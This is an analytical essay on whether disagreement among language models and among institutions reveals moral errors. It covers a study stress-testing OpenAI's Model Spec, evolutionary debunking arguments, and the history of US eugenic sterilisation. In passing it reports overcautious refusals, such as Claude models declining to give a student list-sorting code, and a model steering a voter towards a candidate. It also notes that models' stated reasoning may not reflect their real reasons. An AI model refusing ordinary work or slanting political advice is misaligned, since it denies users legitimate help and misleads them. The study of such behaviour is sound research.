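Models can also agree with people, or with one another, for different reasons. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars, possibly through different mechanisms. For example, people may resent the machine, while a model may repeat a pattern in news reports about accidents.

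The reasons behind a verdict matter because they affect the verdict in the next case. Suppose two learners conclude that a care home should not lock residents' doors at night, one because the residents object and the other because of the risk of fire. If the home then installs locks that open automatically when an alarm sounds, the second learner will approve of them and the first will not. A reviewer who had also compared the learners' reasons, instead of only counting their verdicts as agreement, could have predicted this split and decided in advance which reason should prevail.

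Comparing two learners' reasons can also show how strongly their agreement supports a verdict. If they reach the verdict from separate considerations, an error in one argument need not affect the other. If both cite the same consideration in nearly the same words, they may have learned it from the same source, and their agreement adds less support.

This only works if the stated reasons are the real ones, and there is some cause for doubt. Lee and colleagues examined models' step-by-step reasoning about dilemmas in which the models had previously chosen inaction both times. The reasoning used the language of moral principle in 61% of the dilemmas where the models became consistent and in 62% of those where they merely switched to choosing action both times. Kohli's finding that step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors more alike is another reason for caution.

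A better test is to change the facts that a reason depends on. If a learner's answer gives the risk of fire as the reason to reject the locks, the reviewer can remove that risk from the case and repeat the question. If the answer is still to reject them, it had some other basis, stated or not.

### Evolution as a source of shared error

Language models learn from human writing and human ratings, so a bias common to all people could reach every model, whichever company built it. One possible source of such a bias is natural selection, which the philosopher Sharon Street argued has had an enormous influence on what people value (*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, 2006). Nearly everyone thinks that their own survival matters, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Ancestors inclined to think this way left more descendants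 than those who were not.

Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or right whatever anyone thinks of them. She asks how realists would explain the relation between these independent truths and the attitudes that natural selection favoured. If they deny that there is any relation, then selection pushed human attitudes in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the attitudes had ended up close to it.

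Alternatively, realists can hold that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth. Street objects that this is a weak scientific hypothesis. A parent who feels bound to protect a child will tend to do so, which makes the child more likely to survive. This fully explains why selection favoured the feeling, without assuming that the feeling was correct.

In her view, careful reflection doesn't easily solve the problem, because people can test a value judgment only against other value judgments, which selection has also influenced. Reflective equilibrium would produce a coherent set of judgments from a contaminated starting point. In the terms of Gorbett and colleagues' study, the errors would be consistent, so there would be no contradiction to find.

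Street rejects realism and holds that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things, so she does not conclude that all human values are mistaken. If she is right, an attitude that all people share and would keep after full reflection is not an error. The argument is therefore a problem for a panel of human-trained learners mainly if error is measured against a moral truth that is independent of people's attitudes.

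One realist reply comes from the philosopher David Enoch, who argues that a third factor connects selection with the truth. Selection favoured attitudes that promote survival, and survival is usually good, so those attitudes tend to be roughly correct. On this account, human judgments give a moral learner a reasonable start, and further evidence and argument can correct much of the remaining error.

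Street answers that "survival is good" is one of the judgments in question, so Enoch can't use it to vindicate the rest. Enoch's defenders point out that eyesight raises the same difficulty, because nobody can show that vision is reliable without at some point relying on observation. One of the main points of dispute is whether the two cases are alike. People can check sight against touch and successful predictions, but it is not obvious what could provide a similar check on values.

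Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that evolution explains some moral beliefs better than others. Natural selection should have favoured concern for oneself and one's relatives, but it is much less clear why it would have favoured the principle that everyone's good matters equally. They attribute this principle to reason instead. If they are right, a learner that starts from impartial principles would have a partly separate source of evidence, and its disagreements with a learner that starts from common intuitions would deserve attention.

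Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that impartial concern for everyone's good is empty without some view of what is good for people. The belief that suffering is bad has an obvious evolutionary explanation. If such explanations discredit beliefs, they discredit this one, and if this belief is justified despite its origin, partiality towards one's own children may be too. If Kahane is right, the impartial learner and the intuitive one would still share a source of error in their views about well-being.

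Katia Vavova replies that a critic needs some idea of what the truth is to show that evolution has probably led people away from it. Anyone who sets aside every value judgment as suspect has no way to show that the judgments are wrong. This reply limits how much doubt the argument can justify, but it gives no positive reason to trust the judgments.

Anyone who tried to escape the bias by building a learner that took nothing from human attitudes would face a similar difficulty. The learner might well disagree with all the others, but people would have to use their own values to decide whether its answers were better.

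## Using disagreement among language models to find faults in their written principles

Developers usually write down the values they want a language model to hold, so disagreement among models may point to a fault in the text as well as in the models. A model specification sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one that combines hard rules, defaults that users can change, and short examples of good and bad answers. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

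Written principles influence training, often through another language model that judges whether answers comply with them. If two principles conflict, the judge may reward opposite answers at different times, and models trained on these inconsistent rewards may resolve the conflict in different ways.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, made the most direct test of whether disagreement can locate such faults. They relate their approach to query by committee, a machine-learning technique from 1992. Several models learn from the same labelled examples and then classify new ones. Where the models disagree, the labelled examples have not settled the answer, so the researcher asks an expert to label those cases first. This saves the expert's time, but like any comparison it misses errors that all the models share,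 and for a moral dilemma there may be no expert who can supply the right label.

### From pairs of values to a disagreement score

Zhang and colleagues began with a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in the conversations of Anthropic's Claude models, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs and, for each pair, had language models write a user's question that put the two values in conflict. They then had each question rewritten twice, with the user strongly favouring a different value each time, because models can give bland answers to neutral questions. This produced over 410,000 questions, about 300,000 of which were distinct enough to draw different behaviour.

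Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Claude 4 Opus then scored the answers. For each value in a question, it wrote out seven possible strategies, from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favour), and matched every answer to one of them. The disagreement on a question is

D = max(SD₁, SD₂)

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. Suppose five models score 6, 5, 3, 1 and 1 on social equity and 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5 on business effectiveness. The standard deviations are 2.04 and 1.36, so D is 2.04. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart.

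This measure detects a divided panel much more readily than a single model that disagrees with the rest. If six of the twelve models score 1 and six score 4, D reaches the threshold of 1.5. If eleven models give the same score, D reaches the threshold only when the twelfth model's score is six points away, at the opposite end of the scale. If only one model gave weight to the care-home residents' testimony, D could easily stay below the threshold.

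Zhang and colleagues therefore searched separately for answers at least four points away from those of nine or more of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most of these outliers. Some were clearly faults, such as when Grok 4 told an undecided voter which presidential candidate to choose. Others were overcautious, such as when three Claude models would not simply give a student the code to sort a list of numbers.

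More than 220,000 questions produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 of them produced wide disagreement, with some models favouring a value that others opposed.

### Checking the answers against the text

*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) reports that when two programs built to the same written standard behave differently, engineers usually blame a program, although the standard is sometimes at fault. Zhang and colleagues suspected that faults in the written principles also caused language models to disagree, so they tested the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification then public.

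Three language models acted as judges: Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each read the whole specification, a question and an answer, and ruled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer counted as flagged if most of the judges chose either of the last two. The researchers sampled 1,000 questions from each group:

| Share of questions | Random questions | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
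|---|---|---|
| No answer flagged | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one answer flagged | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five answers flagged | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues sorted the high-disagreement set by degree of disagreement. The judges flagged all five answers on 9.7% of questions at the top of the range and 0.7% at the bottom. Zhang and colleagues regard the questions where all five answers were flagged as the best evidence of a faulty specification. Five very different answers should include at least one that satisfies a coherent set of rules. If none does, it may be impossible to obey all the rules at once.

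In the table, questions with at least one flagged answer were 3.4 times as common in the high-disagreement group, and questions with five flagged answers were 4.6 times as common. Among questions with any flagged answer, the share with all five flagged rose only from 4.6% to 6.2%. Most of the increase could therefore have a simpler explanation, which is that some questions are hard for every model, whether or not the text is at fault.

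Models also break clear rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72% of their test prompts and o3 on 80%. They attribute part of the improvement to OpenAI changing the specification after it trained the older models. Both models were in Zhang and colleagues' group of five, so some of the models' disagreements may reflect different training dates. In a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Zhang and colleagues accept that gaps in the specification may not be the only cause of disagreement.

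### A dilemma about prices

The rates alone cannot distinguish a bad rule from a badly trained model, so much of the argument depends on the examples that Zhang and colleagues read closely. In one, a user asks whether an internet company that serves wealthy cities and poor rural areas should charge the poorer customers less. Social equity favours lower prices, while business effectiveness favours prices that cover the cost of supply. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower prices, and GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

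OpenAI's models also disagreed when a user asked about charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One answer emphasised social equity and another left pricing to the market. Both answers were reasonable, but both broke the Model Spec's principles of taking an objective point of view and having no agenda.

The fault is that the specification requires neutrality without explaining what a neutral answer would be when any recommendation favours one value over another. A model could describe both sides and recommend neither, but the user asked for advice, and the specification is also meant to make models helpful. OpenAI could fix this by adding an example that shows how far a model may go in recommending one option.

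Other dilemmas exposed a direct contradiction in the Model Spec, which tells models to assume that users have good intentions but also restricts dangerous information. If a user asks for information that could help either a researcher or a criminal, answering may break the second rule and refusing may break the first, so no amount of training could make a model comply with both.

Disagreement was useful in these cases because it led readers to particular sentences. The conclusion that the sentences were faulty came from reading them.

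### When models and judges overlook the same breach

The judges often disagreed. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%, and pairs of judges agreed 72% of the time on average. Chance would have produced about 52% agreement, so κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.42. The main result depends heavily on how the researchers combined the verdicts. All five answers failed on 9.7% of the most divisive questions when failure required a majority vote, and on 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough.

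Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the specification. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal because the specification lets a model push back, as a conscientious employee would, while Claude objected because the specification lets users transform their own material. OpenAI can use this disagreement to identify the two passages it needs to reconcile.

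Breaches that all three judges miss are more worrying. The judges were among the twelve models in the study, and o3 was also one of the five whose compliance they assessed. Language models often share errors, so the judges may accept a breach that the tested models also treat as acceptable, and the study then counts it as compliance.

The 0.7% rate on questions with little disagreement therefore does not show that 99.3% of those questions were sound. Bias in the judging could explain the whole difference between 0.7% and 9.7% only if the judges were about fourteen times as likely to notice a fault when the models disagreed. That seems unlikely, so disagreement probably does help to identify faults, but a smaller bias could still have left many faults unnoticed.

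Even a low rate of flagged answers can add up to many cases when most questions produce little disagreement. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 questions produce high disagreement and the other 9,000 produce little. At the rates above, the judges would flag all five answers on 97 of the high-disagreement questions and 63 of the others. A reviewer who looked only at disagreements would miss about 40% of the flagged cases. If the judges noticed only half the faults on which the models agreed, the reviewer would miss 126 faults and find 97.

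The models disagreed little in one flagged case. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges objected because, under the Model Spec, models should present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion and, as in the tobacco example, help without moralising. A reader who thinks the refusals were right could conclude that the rule needs an exception for false medical claims. Either way, the models' behaviour does not match the text, and comparing the models with one another could not have shown this.

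Guo and Wolfe's test uses a firmer standard. They wrote 596 prompts with a short marking guide for each, then checked that the guides gave the same verdicts as people on sample answers. But their prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests. Human labels for the most divisive dilemmas would show more directly how far to trust Zhang and colleagues' judges.

### Correct programs that disagree

Disagreement can also raise a false alarm when every answer is acceptable. In 1989, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson described an example from N-version programming that they called the consistent comparison problem. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so two correct programs that do a calculation in a different order can get slightly different results. The difference rarely matters until a program compares its result with a threshold.

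Suppose a program must open a valve when the pressure is above 100 units. From the same sensor readings, one version calculates 99.9999 and another calculates 100.0001. Both are as accurate as the specification requires, but only the second opens the valve. Rounding to whole numbers moves the disagreement to a different value, because 100.4999 becomes 100 and 100.5001 becomes 101. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson showed that separate versions that make such comparisons cannot be guaranteed to agree.

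Many moral rules contain thresholds. A hospital might respect a patient's refusal of treatment only if the patient understands the decision well enough. Two learners could assess a confused patient almost identically but give opposite verdicts, because one places the patient just above the threshold and the other just below. A reviewer can spot this by asking each learner how close the case was. If both rate it as close, their disagreement is weak evidence that either has learned the wrong values.

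Zhang and colleagues made their questions close calls by setting two legitimate values against each other, so the questions probably produced more false alarms than the same number of questions from everyday use would. In ordinary software, few inputs fall so close to a threshold.

Even when no version is wrong, a disagreement may reveal a gap in the instructions. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a programming task of checking whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another. The instructions don't specify what to do if the word is empty. A model translated the task many times into two formal languages. Most translations within each language agreed, but the two languages led to different readings of the empty case. A vote within either language alone would have hidden a choice that the user should have made.

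Whether an alarm counts as false depends on what the operator is looking for. On 17.9% of the high-disagreement questions, the judges found that all five OpenAI models' answers complied with the specification. These were false alarms for an operator looking for breaches, but Zhang and colleagues interpret such cases as a lack of detail in the specification. In one, a user in danger wanted to build a weapon from household items for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer forms of protection, and the specification gave no reason to prefer these more helpful refusals.

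This is a sensible criticism of the specification, but it makes the method hard to refute. Zhang and colleagues find fault with the specification whether all the answers fail, all of them pass or the judges can't decide. A fairer count of false alarms would need a rule, set in advance, for deciding which differences the specification is meant to allow.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats disagreement more modestly, as a reason to look again. In a software project it describes, the developers tried a second model to save money. The second model disagreed with the first on one item, which turned out to be a mistranslation that had passed earlier checks.

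### Values without a common scale

Value pluralism provides another reason, besides close calls, for careful learners to differ. It is the view, associated with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that there are several basic values, such as liberty and equality, which do not reduce to a single one. Many pluralists add that some conflicts between values have no correct ranking, because no common scale measures both sides.

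The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a way to recognise such conflicts. Suppose a care home can give residents more freedom by leaving their doors unlocked, or keep them safer by locking the doors, and neither policy seems better. The home then improves the first policy slightly by letting residents use the lounge at night. If the two policies had been equal, the improved one would now be better than locking the doors. If it still seems neither better nor worse, the original policies were not equal, and pluralists conclude that neither ranks above the other.

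If pluralism is true, two learners could choose different policies without either being mistaken. Critics reply that one policy may be better even though nobody can tell which, in which case one learner is wrong and their disagreement correctly indicates an error. The number of false alarms therefore depends partly on an unsettled question in philosophy. Even under pluralism, though, a learner has made a mistake if it recommends a policy that gives residents less freedom and less safety than another and has no other advantage.

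Some disagreements may appear only because the test forces a choice. Two learners that have no preference between two options, and pick at random when forced, will disagree half the time. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 language models to choose between pairs of values and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". The models gave one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons.

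Allowing neutral answers should therefore remove many false alarms, but it can also hide real errors. When Mahajan and colleagues offered the same options in concrete dilemmas, some models were neutral in nearly all of them. A panel of such models would rarely disagree, whatever errors they had learned. An operator could record two answers from each model, one with the neutral option and one without, and give more weight to disagreements between models that took a side even when they could have stayed neutral.

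### Rewriting the rules

At least one developer has changed its rules because models disagreed about them, though the rules were for labelling content and were not a model specification. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how the technology company Cisco uses language models to label conversations as harassment, hate speech or non-violent crime. When models from different companies disagree, an AI tool traces the disagreement to a section of the rules and drafts a correction. A person then accepts, changes or rejects it.

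The rules for harassment grew to more than 300 lines. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a user intended harassment in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when they used a one-paragraph definition, and in 0.4 of every 1,000 when they used the full rules. Agreement with people improved much less. In a separate set of test conversations, the first version of the rules missed 65% of the cases that people had labelled as harassment, and a later version missed 48%.

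The remaining disagreements show where this method stops working. In most of the cases Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, the models cited different provisions, each of them real. A person could settle these cases only by deciding how suspicious to be of users, which the rules did not specify. Berlin and Swanda also warn that not every disagreement reveals a gap in the rules and that the tool's suggestions sometimes mislead reviewers.

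More detailed rules can produce agreement on wrong answers. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), language models had to judge whether an automated checker could verify various requirements. Adding a decision procedure, rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples settled some of their disagreements. The models' answers on the settled cases were right 57.7% of the time, whereas always answering "yes" would have been right 74.6% of the time. A different set of eight examples, equally correct, settled a partly different group of cases with 75.9% accuracy. An organisation that measured only the fall in disagreement would have counted both rewrites as improvements.

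Some disagreements may also be worth leaving in the text. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that a single settled document for a whole society would represent only some of its members and present their view as consensus. It proposes that such a document record disagreement and carry it from one version to the next. This suits questions on which pluralists would accept several answers, though a model that must act still needs a way to choose. A firm ruling is more useful for Cisco's labels because customers need a predictable answer.

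OpenAI lists ambiguities that lead to different behaviour among the common reasons for updating the Model Spec, and it accepts that many questions have no moral answer that everyone agrees on. It has revised the document several times since the stress test. In August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), it clarified how models should respond to false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities. In October it reorganised the guidance around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a case. No public evidence appears to connect either revision to Zhang and colleagues' findings.

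Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the five values often conflict and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither a model nor a reader can learn from them what to do in difficult cases. Zhang and colleagues' published dataset contains thousands of difficult cases that OpenAI could use instead, once someone has decided the right answers.

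## Eugenic sterilisation as a moral error shared by many institutions

Institutions can share a moral error for decades, even when each reaches its judgments separately. During the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people against their will because officials considered them unfit to have children. The policy came from eugenics, a movement to improve the population by controlling who reproduced. Teaching American History's *Judgment on Eugenics Law* describes eugenics as a progressive reform that appealed to science and the good of society. *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?* reports that eugenics was widely accepted in American universities before the First World War. Judges, women's organisations and many Protestant ministers also supported it, and the American Eugenics Society held contests for the best eugenic sermon.

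### How the laws spread

Indiana's governor signed the first sterilisation law on 9 April 1907. *A Human Being, and Not a Mere Social Factor* (Leon, 2004) reports that twelve other states followed within a decade and that 23 legislatures had passed such laws by 1927. Officials seldom used the early laws. *Eugenic Sterilization Laws* (Lombardo) estimates that about 3,000 people had been forcibly sterilised by 1924, 2,500 of them in California.

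Virginia passed its sterilisation law in 1924, partly to reduce the cost of public institutions, and officials arranged a test case. They chose Carrie Buck, an unmarried seventeen-year-old with a baby, whose mother already lived in a state asylum. In *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court approved her sterilisation by eight votes to one, and Holmes (1927) wrote for the majority that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". More states then passed similar laws, and the number of operations rose.

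Historians' counts of the states and people involved differ slightly. Lombardo counts 33 states and more than 60,000 people. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* (Tabery, Novak and colleagues, 2023) gives 32 states and over 60,000 people, while an introduction published with Holmes's opinion gives 31 states and almost 70,000 people. The state counts may differ because courts struck down some laws before officials could use them. On any of these counts, about two-thirds of the 48 states had a sterilisation law at some point.

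### One source behind many approvals

The institutions that approved of sterilisation were formally separate, but they relied on a small circle of experts. The biologist Charles Davenport directed the American Breeders' Association, which *Kallmann Syndrome* identifies as the country's first eugenics body. He also founded the Eugenics Record Office, a research institute on Long Island, where Harry Laughlin was superintendent. Both men later helped lead the American Eugenics Society, alongside the director of the American Museum of Natural History. A legislator who consulted a learned society, a research institute and a museum might have heard the same opinion from the same few people each time.

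Much of their evidence came from family histories. In *The Kallikak Family* (1912), the psychologist Henry Goddard blamed one ill-considered union for a growing line of "feeble-minded" descendants. By the late 1920s Goddard no longer believed that feeble-mindedness was incurable, as Leon notes, but legislatures kept passing laws that assumed it was hereditary and permanent.

Laughlin also supplied the legal wording. His model law of 1914 covered people with epilepsy, blind and deaf people, and "orphans, ne'er-do-wells, tramps, the homeless and paupers". Virginia based its act on this text, and other states often copied Virginia's wording after the Supreme Court upheld the act. Their laws were therefore more like copies of one program than separately written versions.

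Shared prejudice was a second common cause, and it could have misled institutions that never read Laughlin. *Feeble-minded* was a vague label. *Racialization and Reproduction* explains that doctors applied it to people who seemed unable to do productive work or conform to normal behaviour. Leon adds that these norms were those of middle-class Protestants of English descent, and that Laughlin urged states to sterilise on racial as well as social grounds. A legislature that did its own research instead of using Laughlin's would probably have reached similar conclusions if its investigators also took poverty or having an illegitimate child as a sign of mental defect.

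In the Buck case, one man's opinion was mistaken for the opinions of several people. Albert Priddy, who ran the asylum, testified that the family belonged to a "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class". Laughlin never met Carrie Buck, but he sent the court a written statement that repeated Priddy's conclusions. Arthur Estabrook, from Laughlin's office, examined her baby with a Red Cross nurse and judged the child below average. The trial judge relied on this assessment, and Holmes later repeated the supposed facts about all three generations.

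Those factual claims were wrong. According to Lombardo, Buck became pregnant because a relative of her foster parents raped her, and her daughter later made the school honour roll. Virginia's law applied to people with hereditary defects, so the decision was an error even by the law's own standard.

In a trial, each side's lawyer is supposed to provide an independent check by looking for mistakes in the other side's case. Buck's lawyer called no witnesses and conceded disputed facts, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*. Lombardo concludes that Buck's lawyer was conspiring with the asylum's lawyer to have the sterilisation law upheld. The higher courts then relied on the record of this one-sided trial.

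### A court that heard both sides

A New York judge had already heard a similar case with a real defence. A state board of three doctors had decided to sterilise Frank Osborn, a 22-year-old whom the state had kept in an asylum since 1907. Rudd (1918) summarised the evidence in *Osborn v. Thomson*. Two members of the board testified that they had never performed the operation, and one of them had never seen it done. The superintendent of the asylum, Dr Bernstein, said he could not think of one patient among his 1,300 whom it would be desirable to sterilise. He explained that Osborn would need just as much supervision afterwards. The head of a Massachusetts school for the feeble-minded had seen no facts to support the claimed benefits of Indiana's law. Even Davenport said he had not advocated the operation and would prefer to keep the sexes apart.

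Rudd overturned the board's decision and remarked that its members apparently knew very little about the subject. Some of the best arguments against sterilisation were therefore available nine years before *Buck v. Bell*, and they came from specialists, including a leader of the eugenics movement. They emerged because Osborn's court-appointed lawyer contested the case.

Bernstein's testimony also implied that sterilisation would work very slowly. He treated feeble-mindedness as a recessive trait, one that appears only in people who inherit the gene for it from both parents. Most copies of a rare recessive gene are in healthy people, whom the laws did not cover. If the gene has frequency q, people choose partners at random and nobody with the trait has children, the gene's frequency in the next generation is

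q′ = q / (1 + q)

Suppose that the trait affects one person in 100, so q is 0.1. After one generation of sterilising everyone affected, q is 1/11 and the trait affects one person in 121. After ten generations it still affects one in 400. The theory of a single gene for feeble-mindedness was wrong, but even people who believed it had reason to doubt the policy. The calculation could not settle the moral question, because a determined eugenicist might have taken it as a reason to sterilise healthy relatives too.

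The witnesses who disagreed about surgery still supported confinement. Bernstein kept his patients segregated from society, and Davenport recommended segregation as the better policy. Comparing their views with the board's would have signalled a possible error in sterilising Osborn, but not in keeping him in an asylum for a decade or more.

### Premises, evidence and interests

Catholics, who became the most organised opponents of sterilisation, started from a different premise. Leon's *An Image of God* describes their belief that every person, however disabled, is made in God's image. If so, the state may not treat someone's body as a means of improving the population.

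Catholics at first drew different conclusions from this premise. In a 1911 debate in a church journal, some theologians argued that vasectomy was a grave mutilation, permissible only to save a life. Others thought the state could sterilise criminals to protect society, and the two sides did not reach agreement. By the mid-1920s most theologians opposed eugenic sterilisation, and Pope Pius XI condemned it in 1930.

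In public, Catholic campaigners mainly used arguments that did not depend on their religion. They questioned the science, the legal safeguards and the way the laws singled out poor people. John Ryan, a priest and moral theologian, objected that the "welfare of the race" either meant nothing definite or meant the welfare of a fortunate majority who did not want to support disabled people. The campaigners' religious beliefs may still have mattered, partly because they gave them a reason to look for flaws in a policy that others accepted.

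Catholics also had interests at stake, since many were immigrants or poor and Laughlin campaigned for limits on immigration too. But the theologians of 1911 argued about mutilation and the powers of the state, which suggests that self-interest does not fully explain Catholic opposition. The number of Catholics in a state affected whether they succeeded. Just over half of them lived in six states, and only two of those, New York and New Jersey, passed sterilisation laws. Courts struck down both. But the laws survived in California and Connecticut, which also had sizeable Catholic populations.

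Some opponents accepted the eugenicists' evidence but rejected their conclusion. *The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913), an editorial for doctors, granted that insanity and feeble-mindedness were hereditary and that the good of the state required people not to pass them on. But it objected that sterilisation would take away a natural right to have children. This is the clearest sign that people who agreed on the evidence could still disagree because their premises differed.

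Judges also began from principles that had little to do with genetics. According to the University of Vermont, New Jersey's 1911 sterilisation law was the first that a court declared unconstitutional. The judge, Garrison, pointed out in 1913 that legislators might think society would benefit from eliminating many other kinds of people. If the state could sterilise people with epilepsy to benefit society, he saw no clear limit to its power.

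Other courts objected only to particular features of the laws, which legislators could correct. *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America* reports that Laughlin drafted his model law because the early ones were legally flawed, and that constitutional scholars reviewed it. Michigan's highest court struck down one law on narrow grounds in 1918 and upheld another in 1925. *Haynes v Lapeer Circuit Judge* (2009) adds that almost every state court stopped opposing the laws in the 1920s. The legal objections had led to better drafting without correcting the moral error, just as a learner can remove a contradiction from its judgments and keep the mistake that caused it.

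On 21 July 1931, Britain's House of Commons voted by 167 to 89 against letting Major Church, a Labour member, introduce a milder bill. It would have allowed the voluntary sterilisation of "mental defectives" with the agreement of relatives, a supervisory board and a magistrate. According to the UK Parliament record of the debate, Church admitted that he saw the bill as a first step towards compulsion. He had prepared it with the Eugenics Society and claimed the support of 53 local councils. The Woman's Leader's *Sterilization of Defectives* (1931) lists the Women's Co-operative Guild among the organisations in favour of such a measure, and Evening Post's *Mental Defective* (1931) names the Bishop of Birmingham and the novelist H. G. Wells as supporters.

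Dr Morgan, also a Labour member, gave the speech against the bill. He disputed the evidence, arguing that the apparent rise in mental deficiency came from better diagnosis and that poor nutrition, infection and birth injuries caused much of the deficiency. He also disputed the premise, because he thought nobody had the right to maim one person for the benefit of others. He called the bill class legislation, observing that no expert had proposed sterilising Europe's royal families, some of whom carried haemophilia. He made errors too, such as suggesting that the survival of the fittest would keep mental deficiency from increasing. Like Davenport, he recommended segregation instead of sterilisation.

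It is unclear how far Morgan's arguments influenced the vote. *Sterilization, Mental Defectives Bill*, a comment in *The Woman's Leader*, blamed the result on members' fear of offending religious voters. *The Woman's Leader* had supported the bill and so had a reason to discount the arguments against it, but some members may well have voted with their constituencies in mind.

Different premises have the most support of the three explanations, because they can account for people who accepted the supposed facts but still opposed sterilisation. Different evidence clearly mattered in Rudd's court. Interests probably helped motivate Catholics and Labour politicians, but they are hard to separate from conviction in people who had both.

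### Voting and comparing

If each state legislature had cast a vote for or against sterilisation, the result would have depended on the date. By 1927, 23 of the 48 states had passed sterilisation laws, just short of a majority. Once about 32 had done so, they would have outvoted the rest, as the other eight Supreme Court justices outvoted Pierce Butler in *Buck v. Bell*. Butler was the only Catholic on the Court, but he wrote no opinion, so his reasons are unknown.

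Comparing the decisions of different institutions would have flagged a possible error by 1913. As Teaching American History recounts, Oregon's voters rejected sterilisation in a referendum that year, and Nebraska's governor vetoed a bill because "man is more than an animal". New Jersey's court gave its ruling the same year. Yet twelve states had sterilisation laws by 1914.

The alarm would not have shown which side was right. It would also have sounded over compulsory vaccination, which many Americans opposed and which Holmes cited as a precedent for sterilisation. Somebody had to examine the dispute over sterilisation, and the Supreme Court did so in 1927, but it used evidence from the experts whose claims were in question and so repeated their error.

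### How the practice ended

In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the state could sterilise a man for stealing chickens three times but not for embezzling money three times. The justices found no basis for thinking that a tendency to steal was inherited any differently from a tendency to embezzle. They left *Buck v. Bell* in place, and the Court has never overruled it.

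The link with Nazi Germany did more damage to the movement's reputation. By Lombardo's count, the Nazis sterilised more than 350,000 people under a 1933 law that borrowed from Laughlin's model. Cohen writes that an SS official on trial at Nuremberg cited the American laws in his defence. After the war, eugenics societies changed their names and moderated their aims, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but many of the same practices continued. North Carolina's programme ran until 1977.

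Utah sterilised at least 830 people, and Tabery and colleagues' study of the state helps to explain why the practice lasted so long. The state's law required officials to show that a person would probably pass on a hereditary defect, but during the 1940s and 1950s it became increasingly clear that genetics did not justify the law. In 1961 legislators removed this requirement and allowed the sterilisation of people in institutions who seemed unlikely to be fit parents. Operations continued into the 1970s.

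The verdict stayed the same after the genetic reason had disappeared, so the policy must have had some other basis. Saving money was probably part of it, as it had been in Virginia. That motive persisted after the laws ended. *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation* describes a report that doctors sterilised at least 144 women in California's prisons between 2005 and 2012 without proper consent. One prison doctor defended the cost as small compared with the savings on welfare.

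### Buchanan on institutions that spread false beliefs

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues in *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (2007) that many eugenicists believed in individual rights but thought that rights did not protect their victims in this case. Some saw hereditary decline as an emergency in which rights had to give way. Others thought that society was defending itself against a threat, or that the people they sterilised lacked the moral status that rights require. Buchanan's account differs from the common explanation that eugenicists cared about total welfare and forgot about individual rights.

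These arguments relied on false beliefs about heredity and about the people concerned. Most supporters had taken these beliefs from scientists, officials and other authorities without testing them, as everyone must do for most of what they know. Buchanan (2009), in *Philosophy and public policy*, concludes that institutions can subvert morality by spreading false factual beliefs, even among people whose moral principles are sound. He therefore wants ethicists to study how institutions form beliefs, a field he calls social moral epistemology, and to look for habits and safeguards that protect people from such errors.

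If he is right, moral learners need separate sources of fact as well as separate moral theories. Suppose one learner maximises welfare and another protects rights except in emergencies. If both accept the same textbook's claim that hereditary decline threatens the nation, both may approve of sterilisation, and their agreement would look like strong support for it because their theories are so different.

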